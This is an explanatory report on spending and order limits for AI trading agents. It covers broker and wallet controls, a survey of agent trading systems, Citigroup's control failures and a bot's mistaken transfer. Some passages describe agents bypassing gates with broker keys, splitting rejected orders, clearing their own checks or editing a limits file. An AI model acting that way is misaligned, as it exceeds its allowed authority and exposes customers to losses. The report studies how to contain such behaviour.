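Crypto wallets can limit payments that don't go through a broker. Circle's *agent wallets* let the owner set daily or monthly spending limits and lists of approved or blocked addresses. Circle also screens transfers against sanctions before submitting them to the blockchain. The spending limits are in USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, but the wallets can also hold other coins, so an owner would want to check which limit, if any, covers those.

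In Circle's service, the provider screens transactions for sanctions before they go out. A smart contract can enforce a limit on the blockchain itself, so a transfer above the limit fails even if the agent's computer and the wallet provider's systems are both faulty. The contract can easily compare quantities of coins, but a limit in dollars requires an outside price feed, which can be late or wrong. The limit may also be difficult to change, and if nobody can alter the contract, nobody can fix a bug in it. If someone is given that power, anyone who obtains their key could change the limit.

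### How common binding limits are

Wang and Saxena's survey gives the best available count. They ran six searches on the code-sharing site GitHub and found 765 distinct projects, which a keyword filter reduced to 468. They read these and kept the 215 in which a language model makes, proposes or approves options decisions, or that give a model the means to do so. Most of these projects are new, and 129 were created in the two weeks around a single hackathon. They also looked for systems in brokers' documentation and research papers.

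They scored 26 systems in detail. These included every broker interface they found, the two academic systems, and every open-source project with at least 20 GitHub stars. They added nine less popular projects to cover a wider range of designs. For each of 18 safeguards, a system scored "full" if code, configuration or platform policy enforced the safeguard outside the model. It scored "partial" if the safeguard was optional, depended on the model following an instruction, or could be cleared by the agent itself. It scored "none" if the public documents didn't mention the safeguard.

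| Group | Systems scored | Can place orders | Enforce a limit outside the model | Can trade with no mandatory human step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broker interfaces | 8 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Open source, at least 20 stars | 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Open source, fewer stars | 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Academic | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 26 | 22 | 10 | 17 |

Of the 22 systems that can place orders, 10 enforce a limit outside the model, 7 partly meet this criterion, and 5 document no such limit. Seventeen of the 22 can trade without a mandatory human step. Ten of those have no approval step, and the other seven have one that is off by default, can be removed through a documented setting, or can be completed by the agent itself.

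The figure of 10 out of 22 probably overstates how common enforced limits are. Six of the ten systems come from the group that Wang and Saxena picked for variety, and they say that group can't support claims about how common anything is. Without it, 4 of 15 systems enforce a limit.

"Limit" here also includes mandatory human confirmation, which appears to be how Interactive Brokers and TradeStation, two of the three broker interfaces with full marks, qualify. The evidence listed for the third, tastytrade, describes only a check that the agent completes itself, which seems to conflict with the scoring rule that the agent must not be able to clear the control. So the count of three doesn't mean that three brokers cap the size of an agent's order.

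The scores could also understate the actual controls. They come from public documents and code at one moment. Brokers with access to American exchanges must run pre-trade checks, but a check that nobody documented for the agent interface would have scored "none". The autonomy ratings assume the most permissive settings available to a customer, so many accounts will be more tightly controlled. However, a documented safeguard counts as present even if a customer has switched it off.

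One person did the initial scoring, and a language model helped score the 13 systems added later. Wang and Saxena rechecked some scores, again with a model's help, but had no second human scorer and report no measure of agreement. The line between "full" and "partial" therefore depends on one person's judgment. The survey also leaves out trading firms' private systems and agents that trade only shares.

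None of the 26 systems earned full marks for authenticating the text its agent reads or for checking market data against an independent source, a result that is less sensitive to these choices. Existing limits mostly restrict the order without checking the information behind it.

### How platforms separate an agent's money

Robinhood restricts an outside agent mainly by giving it a separate account. According to the launch announcement, the agent can use only the money that the customer deposits there. A customer who keeps $100,000 at Robinhood and moves $5,000 into the agent's account has capped the agent's purchases at $5,000 without writing a rule. The agent can still put all $5,000 into one stock, but the cap doesn't depend on the agent's behavior. The credit card that Robinhood offers to agents has a more explicit control, a spending limit that only the customer can change.

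An agent connected to Robinhood can place trades only in its own account, but it can read the balances, positions, account numbers and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* warns that data shared with an outside AI provider leaves the company's security environment. It also states that Robinhood doesn't supervise, monitor or audit outside agents.

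For in-app agents, Robinhood's platform itself prompts customers to approve trades by default. For outside agents, Robinhood warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to. The order preview doesn't prevent unapproved trades, because it is a separate call that the agent can skip. Finder's guide to the product described trade approvals as still rolling out.

Coinbase also offers isolated portfolios, which keep money separate from a customer's main account. When the service launched in June, customers could choose either one, and Coinbase promised that rules on trade size, spending and what the agent could interact with would come "soon". Its later documentation lists maximum trade sizes and daily limits among the controls. Finder also lists permissions for particular assets, but these aren't in the documentation's overview.

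The overview says each agent operates in an isolated portfolio. However, Coinbase's setup instructions tell agents to bring up a dedicated portfolio only if the user asks about portfolios or limiting access. A customer should therefore check which portfolio an agent is using before relying on the separation.

Coinbase says its spending limits don't apply when an agent closes a position, or to exits attached to an order, which sell automatically at a chosen profit or loss. This is sensible, because an agent that has used up its daily limit should still be able to reduce its risk. The limits also don't apply to conversions or to transfers between the customer's own portfolios. The transfer exception matters if the agent has permission to use more than one portfolio, since it could move money into the one that was supposed to cap its losses.

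Finder reports that Webull's server connects to the customer's primary brokerage account, and found no mention of a separate account for agents in Webull's disclosures.

At tastytrade, an agent has to simulate an order before submitting it. The simulation returns a token, a code that the agent must present with the real order within 60 seconds. Wang and Saxena point out that the same agent requests and uses the token. The procedure can catch an order that would fail on a technicality or that changed between the two steps, but not a decision that was wrong from the start, because the agent will simulate the wrong order and then submit it.

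Interactive Brokers' AI drafts an instruction, and the customer reviews and submits it in a separate part of the platform. This kind of confirmation is an independent check because the agent can't complete it, but its value depends on how well the customer can judge the order.

### Separate credentials and least privilege

A gate helps only if the agent can't bypass it. Agents usually bypass a gate by using a credential, a secret key or login that a broker accepts as authority to act on an account. If a customer builds a gate on a laptop but also gives the agent the broker's trading key, the agent can send orders directly to the broker. It might do so without intending to evade the rules, for example by trying another tool that seems to do the same job after an order fails.

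It is safer for the gate to hold the broker's key and for the agent to hold a key that works only at the gate. The customer keeps a third credential for changing limits, approving held orders and withdrawing money. In the example account, the agent could repeatedly propose an order for $12,000, but its key would not let it send that order to the broker or raise the ceiling.

Least privilege is the principle that each program gets only the permissions its job requires. Coinbase supports this by giving each key its own permissions. A key without the Trade permission can't place orders, and one without the Transfer permission can't move funds between portfolios. Coinbase also checks the customer's approval on every call, so the restriction doesn't depend on code on the customer's computer. However, its setup guide for terminal users tells them to enable both Trade and Transfer. An agent that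 only buys and sells within one portfolio has no obvious need for Transfer. Leaving it off prevents the agent from bringing in funds from other portfolios, so the portfolio's balance limits how much it can spend.

The crypto exchange Kraken recommends giving each strategy a sub-account with its own balance and keys, so that a strategy that loses everything can't draw on the others' funds. It also suggests using a read-only key for monitoring and starting a new strategy with a small balance, which the customer can increase later. Separate keys make it easier to shut off one agent without interrupting the rest.

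The drawback is that Kraken has no single call that returns the combined portfolio, so the customer's software has to add up the sub-accounts. Five agents that each stay within a $5,000 limit on the same stock could together hold $25,000 of it, and no individual sub-account would show a problem.

Wang and Saxena gave full marks for least privilege to only 3 of the 26 surveyed systems. Robinhood, which uses a dedicated account, was the only broker among the three. Its system can still access the customer's other data, so full marks don't mean that access is limited in every respect.

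### When a check cannot run

Every gate will sometimes be unavailable because a server crashes, a connection drops or a price feed stops. Someone has to decide in advance whether the gate will then fail open, letting orders through unchecked, or fail closed, rejecting them. Coinbase fails closed in one common case, rejecting an order it can't value if a spending limit applies. Raven-Agent similarly rejects orders that are based on outdated market data.

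Failing closed is usually the better default for an agent, because its other information may also be wrong during an outage, and software can send many orders before a person notices. But even a well-written gate fails open if the agent's program treats a missing reply from it as permission to go ahead. Giving the gate the only trading key prevents this, because the agent then can't send orders to the broker except through the gate.

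Rule checks usually add little delay. Comparing a few numbers takes far less time than a language model needs to write its request, and the models in Prediction Arena acted only every 15 to 45 minutes. Delay matters more for firms that compete to trade in fractions of a second. A retail agent will probably wait much longer for a person's approval than for a computer's check.

Outages cost more, and the cost depends on which order the gate stops. Suppose the gate is down for ten minutes while the agent wants to buy 40 shares at $100.20, and the price rises to $101.50. The customer's money stays in cash during the outage, and the customer then pays $52 more or skips the purchase. Now suppose the account holds 200 shares at $100 and the agent wants to sell because of bad news. If the price falls to $94 before the gate recovers, the delay costs $1,200, because the blocked sale left the customer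 exposed to a risk that the agent was trying to reduce.

One remedy is to place a stop order with the broker in advance, so that the broker sells if the price falls to a chosen level. The order works even when the agent and the gate are offline, although in a fast market the sale may happen well below that level. Another is a simpler backup route that accepts only sales. This route must still check that the account owns the shares, because otherwise a sale could open a short position, which is a bet on a falling price with no maximum loss.

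A lost reply can lead to duplicate orders. The gate may pass an order to the broker and then lose its connection to the agent, which assumes the order failed and sends it again. If the order is the purchase of 45 shares for $4,491, and $12,000 of purchases have already been made that day, the gate would pass the original and three copies, bringing the total to $29,964, before the $30,000 limit stopped a fifth order. To prevent this, the agent's program can give each intended trade a unique reference and reuse it on every retry, so that the gate recognises the copies. The program should also check what happened to the first order before sending anything else.

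Restarting the program can weaken the daily limit in a similar way if the gate keeps its running total only in memory. The total returns to zero, and an agent that has already bought $29,000 of shares can buy another $30,000. The gate should rebuild the total from the broker's records, including orders still waiting in the market, before it accepts a new order.

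## Limits on a single order

Most mistakes in a single order are a wrong quantity, value or price, or a repeat of an earlier order. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the UK's rules for firms that trade by algorithm, requires limits on quantity, value and price for every financial instrument. A gate can check for all four mistakes with a line or two of code each, but choosing the thresholds is harder.

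### The four checks

Two of the checks are simple maximums:

quantity ≤ maximum quantity

notional value ≤ maximum value

A quantity limit is useful even alongside a value limit, because a value limit works only if the price is right. Suppose a share trades at $48 and a faulty feed shows $4.80. A market order for 2,000 shares would appear to be worth $9,600, and the example account's gate would send it to the customer for approval. With a limit of 500 shares, the gate would reject the order whatever price the feed showed.

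Quantity limits have to differ between instruments because the same number of shares can be worth very different amounts. At 50 cents a share, for example, 500 shares are worth only $250. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, recommends setting a suitable maximum for each type of instrument and refusing any order for an instrument that has no limit yet. It also recommends repeating the check whenever an order changes, because otherwise an agent could place an order for 20 shares and then amend it to 2,000.

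The price collar compares the order's price with the market's:

|order price − reference price| ÷ reference price ≤ tolerance

An order to buy at no more than $52.80 may fill at a lower price. If sellers are asking $48.05, the first shares cost $48.05. But if only a few shares are available at that price, the order keeps buying at higher prices until it is complete or reaches $52.80. A collar limits how far an order can follow the price up. It can also catch an agent that has confused the prices of two companies.

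This formula treats deviations above and below the same way. An order to buy at $43.20 is also 10% away from $48, so the example account's gate would reject it, although it would probably wait in the order book. A customer who wants the agent to place low bids in case the price drops would need a one-sided collar, which rejects only purchases priced too high and sales priced too low.

Market orders have no limit price to check, so the gate can turn them into limit orders at the edge of the collar. For a purchase, that would be $48.96 when the middle of the quote is $48. Exempting order types that are hard to check is riskier. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of its findings at brokers, lists leaving some orders out of the price check, such as limit orders for the closing auction, as a failing. FINRA also recommends a substitute reference price, such as the last sale or the previous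 day's close, when the usual one is missing. The example account's gate rejects the order instead, which is safer when overnight news has made the previous day's close irrelevant.

A duplicate-order check counts recent orders that match the new one and lets it through if

matching orders in the past *w* seconds < number permitted

*Pre-Trade Risk Check Limits*, a specification from the software vendor B2BITS, limits how many matching orders can be sent per second. Orders match if they have the same security, side, price and user. A one-second window suits a program stuck in a loop, but a language model that gets no reply to an order may take half a minute to resend it. A check for agents therefore needs a longer window, perhaps ten minutes. The longer window will also stop some deliberate repeats, such as a second purchase after the price has fallen and recovered, so it is better to hold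 a suspected duplicate for a person to review than to reject it.

In 2021, Citigroup's London broker, Citigroup Global Markets, accidentally disabled its check for duplicate orders. It had switched off a different check because another system already performed it, and a software bug switched off the duplicate check as well. That May, the broker began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single share. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks and the largest investment firms, reports in its *Final Notice* (2024) that the broker had generated 1,066,493 of these orders by the time its staff stopped the program. The broker's monitoring did not detect the problem because the disabled check produced no alerts.

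### Four orders in the example account

Suppose the middle of a share's quote is $48 and the agent has bought nothing yet today. The gate considers each of these orders separately:

| Order | Value | Distance from midpoint | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy 200 at $48.00 | $9,600 | 0% | Ask a person |
| Buy 2,000 at $48.00 | $96,000 | 0% | Reject, above $10,000 |
| Buy 100 at $52.80 | $5,280 | 10% | Reject, outside the 2% collar |
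| Buy 20 at $48.00 | $960 | 0% | Allow |

The second order is the first with a zero added by mistake, and the fourth is the first with a zero dropped, which no maximum can catch. These limits would also miss an order for 100 shares from an agent that meant to buy 10, because the order is worth only $4,800. A fixed limit catches a tenfold error only if the intended order was worth more than a tenth of the limit. An agent that usually trades $400 at a time therefore needs a much lower limit than one that usually trades $4,000.

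### Hard blocks and soft blocks

The EU requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends adding soft blocks. ESMA's non-binding February 2026 briefing describes hard blocks as controls that stop orders exceeding set limits on price, value or quantity, and that cap the number of messages and repeated executions of a strategy. Soft blocks use the same kinds of measure with lower thresholds, and warn the trader, who may override them.

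ESMA does not count a mechanism that holds an order as a hard block if the trader or the trading desk can override it. Traders also must not be able to get around a hard block by changing the limit or splitting the order into smaller ones. Any change to the limit needs a thorough review that involves the firm's risk management and compliance staff.

Some of Citigroup's limits would have failed this test. The system its equity derivatives traders used to quote prices to clients blocked anything above a maximum value, but the traders could change that maximum themselves. They changed it about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021, and 31 of those changes were increases. The firm's policy required approval for such changes, but the PRA found that the traders didn't know this.

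A trading agent is in the trader's position, so a $10,000 limit in a settings file that the agent can edit is not a hard block in ESMA's sense. Soft blocks need more adaptation. ESMA recommends that overriding one should take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details, because this makes a person look at them again. A language model can re-enter the details immediately without reconsidering anything, so the example account's $5,000 threshold sends the order to a person instead of returning a warning to the agent.

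### Choosing a limit

ESMA expects firms to write down how they set their limits and to support them with quantitative data. FINRA has found brokers whose thresholds were unreasonable for their business, and others that couldn't show why theirs were reasonable. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that stronger firms set different limits for different types of algorithm and asset, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

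Past orders are the natural starting point. Suppose the customer sent every order to a person for the agent's first few months, then went back over 1,000 of them and marked each as sound or mistaken:

| Order value | Sound orders | Mistaken orders | Average value of mistaken orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to $2,500 | 700 | 6 | $1,000 |
| $2,500 to $5,000 | 200 | 3 | $4,000 |
| $5,000 to $10,000 | 70 | 3 | $7,000 |
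| $10,000 to $20,000 | 9 | 2 | $15,000 |
| Above $20,000 | 1 | 6 | $60,000 |

A lower limit stops more mistakes but also rejects more sound orders. To compare the two, assume that rejecting a sound order costs $15 in delay and missed trades, and that undoing a mistaken order loses 3% of its value. Then

cost = $15 × sound orders rejected + 3% × total value of mistaken orders passed

| Hard limit | Sound orders rejected | Mistaken orders passed | Cost |
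| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2,500 | 280 | 6 | $4,380 |
| $5,000 | 80 | 9 | $1,740 |
| $10,000 | 10 | 12 | $1,320 |
| $20,000 | 1 | 14 | $2,085 |
| None | 0 | 20 | $12,870 |

The $10,000 limit is the cheapest even though it lets through 12 of the 20 mistakes, because those 12 are small. Most of the saving comes from stopping the six largest orders, which every limit in the table does. The best limit depends on the assumed costs. For example, if rejecting a sound order cost only $1, the best limit in the table would be $2,500.

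Based on the same figures, the soft block at $5,000 would send 73 orders to the customer for review, including three mistaken orders that would have cost $630 in total. Even if the customer caught all three, the reviews would be worthwhile only if each took less than about $8.60 worth of the customer's time.

Order history is an imperfect guide. Twenty mistakes are a small sample, and the worst one may not have happened yet. If a limit was already in force, all completed trades will fall within it, so the customer also needs a record of rejected orders. The agent can also trade differently after a new instruction or model version. ESMA tells firms to consider the full range of signals their systems could act on, and specifically mentions signals from generative AI. For an agent, that means considering the largest order it could send as well as the orders it has already sent.

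A customer's risk tolerance can justify a lower limit than the order history alone would support. A $10,000 order commits 10% of the example account. A customer who never wants to put more than 5% into one decision should set the limit at $5,000, even though this would reject 80 sound orders.

The type of instrument matters because the same order can be trivial in one share and disruptive in another. Many firms compare an order's size with the share's average daily volume, the number of shares that normally trade in a day:

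quantity ÷ average daily volume ≤ maximum share of volume

Order size limits and price collars need to reflect how actively a share trades. An order for 200 shares is negligible if a million trade each day, but it is a fifth of the daily volume if only 1,000 do. If buyers of a rarely traded share bid $9.50 and sellers ask $10.50, the asking price is already 5% above the midpoint, so a 2% collar would reject every purchase that could go through immediately. Some firms also adjust these limits during the day.

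A rejected order can cost a firm millions of dollars. In May 2018, a client asked Citigroup Global Markets to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the day's closing price, which should have left the firm with no position. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million maximum. Staff split the purchase in two and entered an order for 2 million shares in the closing auction with no price limit, but they didn't notice until after the auction that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The unmatched purchase pushed up the closing price, and the firm lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning, according to the PRA.

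The example account has a smaller version of this problem, because its $10,000 maximum also applies to sales. If the agent buys 200 shares at $48 and the price rises to $60, the holding is worth $12,000 and the gate will reject an order to sell all of it. A higher limit for selling shares the account already owns would fix this.

### Trigger counts and retesting

ESMA expects firms, at a minimum, to record how many times each control triggers over a set period and to use these counts when they review their limits. The counts can be hard to interpret. A hundred rejections in a week might mean that the limit is too low or that the agent kept resubmitting one bad order. No rejections might mean that the agent behaved well, that the limit is far too high, or that the check has stopped running, as happened with Citigroup's duplicate check.

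The count is easier to interpret alongside the share of held orders that people released and the size of the largest order that passed. If people release every held order, either the threshold is too low or nobody is reading the requests. If the limit is $10,000 and no order has exceeded $900, the customer could lower the limit considerably without rejecting any of the agent's usual orders. A deliberately oversized test order shows whether the check still works, and FINRA lists confirming that hard blocks trigger as an example of good practice.

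ESMA expects firms to test controls before using them, after a major change to the algorithm that contains them, and after any event that suggests they aren't working. It also treats a major change in market conditions as a reason to retest, and considers it good practice to retest after every change to a limit. FINRA expects brokers to review their controls at least once a year and to document the review. It also wants brokers to return temporarily raised limits to their original values.

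A customer with an agent should probably also retest the limits after switching to a new model, because the new model may send different orders even though the gate's arithmetic stays the same. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting a trading algorithm after retraining or changing its machine-learning components, and a model upgrade is at least as large a change.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

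On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the order screen's field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the value of the basket. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

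The trader checked the value, but in only one of the fields that displayed it. A data feed was down, and the software had replaced the missing index price with −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a $58 million sale. Other fields on the same screen displayed the correct value.

At 08:56 a pop-up window presented 711 warnings in one list, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks. One soft block applied to baskets worth more than $100 million, but because of the missing data it showed only a message that the system couldn't find the basket's value. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling through them. A final window showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

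The firm's controls had by then stopped more than half of the basket, and they went on to stop most of the rest:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks on each stock's value or quantity | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the algorithmic trading system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
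| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm was meant to spread the sales over the day, which limited the damage. At 09:07 the trader looked at the desk's overall position, saw a large and growing bet against European shares, and went back to the order. The trader tried several times to cancel it and succeeded at 09:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges in 13 countries. An index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

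The most important missing control was a hard block on the basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had used a $4 billion block since 2013, but the firm had never extended it to London. The FCA concluded that this block would have cancelled every order. A hard block at 95% of average daily volume would have done the same, but the London desk applied that block to orders sent directly to exchanges and not to those that went through its algorithms.

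Other controls had poorly chosen limits. The hard block on each stock's value was set at $2 billion, about 34 times the entire basket that the trader meant to sell. Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. This control suspended only eight of the orders.

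Within two weeks Citigroup had cut the limit for each stock to $250 million, restored the 5% threshold and added both missing hard blocks in London. The new limit on a whole basket was $4 billion, as in New York. That limit would stop a repeat of this mistake, but it is about 69 times the intended sale of $58 million, so an order entered as $580 million by mistake would not trigger it.

In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup Global Markets £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, about £61.6 million in total after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine covered failings from 2018 to 2022. The firm had received warnings about its soft blocks well before the incident. In August 2020, its own auditors reported that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

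### Lobstar Wilde's transfer

The trading bot Lobstar Wilde also misread a figure that looked right. On 22 February 2026, a stranger asked it for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, then worth about $320. The bot often gave people a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, a coin that strangers had named after it, but this time it sent all the LOBSTAR it held.

The bot's creator, Nik Pash, writing as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, ruled out an attack and traced the mistake to a crash. A tool name had exceeded a 200-character limit, which made the conversation impossible to continue, so Pash started a new one. The bot read its old messages and resumed giving away coins, but it no longer had the information that LOBSTAR's creators had given it 5% of the supply. It bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR, checked its balance, found 52 million coins and treated them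 all as coins it had just bought.

The size of the loss depends on which price you use. Pash valued the transfer at about $450,000. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the coins were worth about $441,000 at the market price, but the recipient sold them within about 15 minutes for about $40,000, probably because there weren't enough buyers for so many coins at once.

A limit of $1,000 per payment would have stopped the transfer at any of these valuations, while still allowing the bot's usual gifts and the $500 payments it later made to people who completed tasks. A $50,000 limit, equal to the money Pash had put into the wallet, would have been less dependable, because a gate that valued the coins at the $40,000 they sold for would have let the transfer through.

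*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compensates users when an agent breaks a promise. One of its five example rules caps the size of each payment. A program compares the agent's recorded actions with the rules. In tests on three benchmarks, it detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% when the agent's software recorded approvals and other relevant facts as structured data. The check runs after the payment, so the system can compensate the user from a deposit made by the agent's provider but cannot stop the transfer.

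The cap also has to cover every coin in the wallet. Pash had funded it with SOL, so a limit on SOL payments alone would not have applied to this transfer. The size of his deposit did not limit the loss either, because strangers had sent the bot most of what it gave away. The gate may not have a reliable price for a coin that is only days old, in which case it needs to reject the payment or limit the number of coins.

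## Limits on the total of many orders

The example account's gate would reject a single order for $29,400 of the toolmaker's shares. But it would pass six orders for 49 shares at $100 each, worth $4,900 apiece and $29,400 in total, without the customer's approval. It would reject a seventh because that would bring the day's purchases to $34,300, above the $30,000 limit. By then the agent would have put almost 30% of the account into one company.

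*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which a gate that checks orders one at a time can reject an order for 60 lots and accept six orders for 10 lots each at the same price. An agent may split an order this way without trying to get around the rules, because a smaller order is an obvious next attempt when the gate rejects a large one and returns the reason.

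One fix is to also apply the single-order thresholds to the day's total for each share. The first $4,900 order would still pass. The second would bring the total to $9,800 and need approval, and the gate would reject the third. The rule would also hinder an agent buying gradually for a good reason. Nandi and colleagues measured a similar drawback when they asked the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 to buy 40 lots cheaply. It completed about 60% of the purchase on average, and a cap on the total of its waiting orders lowered that by 5 percentage points (95% interval 0.5 to 10).

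### What counts towards each limit

Cumulative limits differ in what they add up and in how an agent that has reached one gets capacity back.

| Limit | What counts towards it | When capacity returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily value | Today's purchases, plus purchase orders still open | At a fixed time each day |
| Open orders | The number or value of orders waiting in the market | When an order fills or expires, or the agent cancels it |
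| Gross position | Long positions plus short positions | When either side shrinks |
| Net position | Long positions minus short positions | When the two sides move closer together |
| Credit | What the customer could owe the broker | When the customer pays, sells or cancels orders |
| Loss from peak | The fall from the account's highest value | When the account recovers, or a person resets the peak |
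| Message rate | New orders, changes and cancellations in a short period | As old messages drop out of the period |
| Repeated execution | How many times a strategy has run | When a person turns the strategy back on |

If a daily limit resets at a fixed time, an agent can trade twice the intended amount within minutes of the reset. A crypto agent with a $30,000 limit that resets at midnight could buy $30,000 of coins at 11:59 p.m. and another $30,000 two minutes later. Applying the limit to the trailing 24 hours prevents this. Nandi and colleagues use a trailing window of 30 minutes for one of their rules, which stops new orders from an account that has submitted at least 20 orders and cancelled more than 90% of them.

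A daily limit also only controls how fast an agent buys. The example account could hold $90,000 of one stock after three days without breaking the limit. A position limit covers everything the account holds, whenever the agent bought it. Xia and colleagues give the example of a 10% cap on any single stock's share of a portfolio, which would stop the agent after two of its $4,900 orders. A rising price can push a holding over the limit without a new order, so the gate should then reject further purchases but still allow sales.

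Gross and net limits matter for accounts that can bet on falling prices. A fund with $60,000 of shares and $50,000 of short positions has a net position of $10,000 and a gross position of $110,000. The net figure is a reasonable guide to what the fund would lose if the whole market fell. But the fund would lose on both sides if its shares fell while the ones it had bet against rose.

The market access rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to set a credit limit for each customer in advance and to reject orders that would exceed it. While the SEC was drafting the rule, one commenter proposed counting only completed trades, so that a broker would block further orders after a customer had gone over the limit. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) rejected this because exposure can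 build up very quickly, and it requires brokers to count orders when they enter the market.

The SEC allows brokers to discount open orders that are unlikely to trade. Suppose an agent keeps 20 buy orders of $4,900 each waiting below the market price. They total $98,000, but if only one in ten normally fills, a broker's model might count them as $9,800. But a sudden fall in the market could fill all 20 at once. The SEC expects brokers to keep checking the accuracy of these models, and suggests a warning when a customer gets close to the limit.

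The loss from an account's peak, or drawdown, is

(highest value − current value) ÷ highest value

If the example account rises from $100,000 to $110,000 and then falls to $99,000, it has lost 1% of the deposit but 10% from its peak. The calculation has to adjust for deposits and withdrawals, because otherwise withdrawing $20,000 at the peak would look like an 18% loss.

RTS 6, the European Commission's technical standard for firms that trade by algorithm, requires the trading system to switch off after a strategy has run a set number of times and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A timed reset would let a program stuck in a loop carry on. Before deploying an algorithm, firms must also set limits on the number of orders and instruments and the positions a strategy may build, among other things.

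### Five limits in a prediction-market agent

Raven-Agent, the prediction-market agent whose risk checks run outside the prompt, combines several of these. Wang and colleagues list five hard limits:

1. A maximum value for each trade.
2. A maximum total for all open positions.
3. A maximum for contracts tied to the same event.
4. A stop-loss, which closes a position once it has lost a set fraction of its cost.
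5. A drawdown halt, which blocks new positions once the account has fallen too far from its peak.

The third limit deals with bets that look separate but depend on the same outcome. In March 2026 the agent considered contracts on whether crude oil would reach $100, $105, $110 and $120 by the end of the month. A trader who bet $500 against each would win all four bets if oil stayed below $100 and lose all four if it reached $120. No single bet is large, but the full $2,000 depends on the price of oil. A $1,000 cap per event would block the third bet, but it would not cover related bets on different events, such as one on oil and one on inflation.

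Nobody has measured what the event cap contributes. Raven-Agent's checks reduced the loss on fixed $10 bets in the replay of archived forecasts, but they also removed bets with old market data, low confidence or too little liquidity, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one check. It could also be chance. The 95% interval for the return runs from -20.6% to +11.5% with the checks and from -24.7% to +3.2% without them. The stop-loss had no effect, because the replay held every position until the market resolved, or until a fixed valuation date if it was still open.

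Another policy in the replay made the same 58 bets with the same total stake of $580, but bet more where the forecast profit was highest. It lost 55.5% because some of those forecasts were badly wrong. This is indirect evidence for capping each bet, although Wang and colleagues didn't test a cap by itself.

### Orders that arrive together

A check on the running total can fail, even when every limit is set correctly, if the gate checks two orders at once. Suppose the example account has bought $26,000 of shares today and the agent sends two orders for $3,500 at the same moment. Two copies of the gate's program handle them in parallel. Each reads the total as $26,000, adds $3,500, gets $29,500 and passes its order, so the account has now committed $33,000.

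To prevent this, the gate can reserve capacity before it passes an order, and do the check and the reservation in one step that nothing else can interrupt:

```
in one uninterruptible step:
    if bought_today + reserved + value <= 30000:
        reserved = reserved + value
        go on to the other checks
    else:
        REJECT
```

Whichever order the gate handles second then finds only $500 left. Here is what happens if order A comes first and is for 35 shares at no more than $100:

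| Event | Bought today | Reserved | Available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before either order | $26,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Gate reserves $3,500 for order A | $26,000 | $3,500 | $500 |
| Gate rejects order B | $26,000 | $3,500 | $500 |
| Order A buys 20 shares at $99.50 | $27,990 | $1,500 | $510 |
| Exchange confirms cancellation of the other 15 | $27,990 | $0 | $2,010 |

When an order fills, the gate counts the reserved money as spent and releases the $10 left over because the shares cost slightly less than the limit price. If the order is cancelled, the gate releases the rest, but it should wait until the exchange confirms the cancellation, since the order may trade while the request is on its way. If the exchange or one of the gate's later checks rejects an order, the gate releases the whole amount. If no reply arrives, the reservation has to stay until the broker's records show what happened.

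For a market order, the gate could reserve the order's value at the upper edge of the price collar. If the midpoint is $100 and the upper edge is $102, it would reserve $3,570 for 35 shares.

Orders awaiting a person's approval need reservations too. If an account with a $30,000 daily limit has bought $20,000 today and an $8,000 order is pending, the agent should be able to spend only $2,000 more. Otherwise the customer might approve an order that no longer fits within the limit. But a customer who is asleep can tie up most of the day's remaining limit, so it makes sense for unanswered requests to expire, perhaps after 15 minutes.

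The same problem arises with sell orders, which can add up to more shares than the account holds. Under US short-selling rules, an investor who owns 1,000 shares and simultaneously enters several orders to sell 1,000 each can count only one of them as a sale of shares they own, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Staff Clarifies Regulation SHO FAQ 2.5(B) on Order Marking*. An agent could easily oversell when a stop order is already open. If an account holds 200 shares with a stop order on all of them and the agent sends another order to sell all 200, both orders could execute in a falling market and leave the account 200 shares short. A gate that reserves shares for open sell orders would block the second order until the agent cancelled the stop order.

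### Parent and child orders

Traders often split a large order so that it moves the price less. An algorithm sends the whole trade, called the parent order, to the market as a series of smaller child orders.

ESMA says that value and quantity limits on the child orders alone are not enough, because every child can be within the limits while the parent is far outside them. It expects firms to check the parent order, each child order and the running total of the children. The last check is

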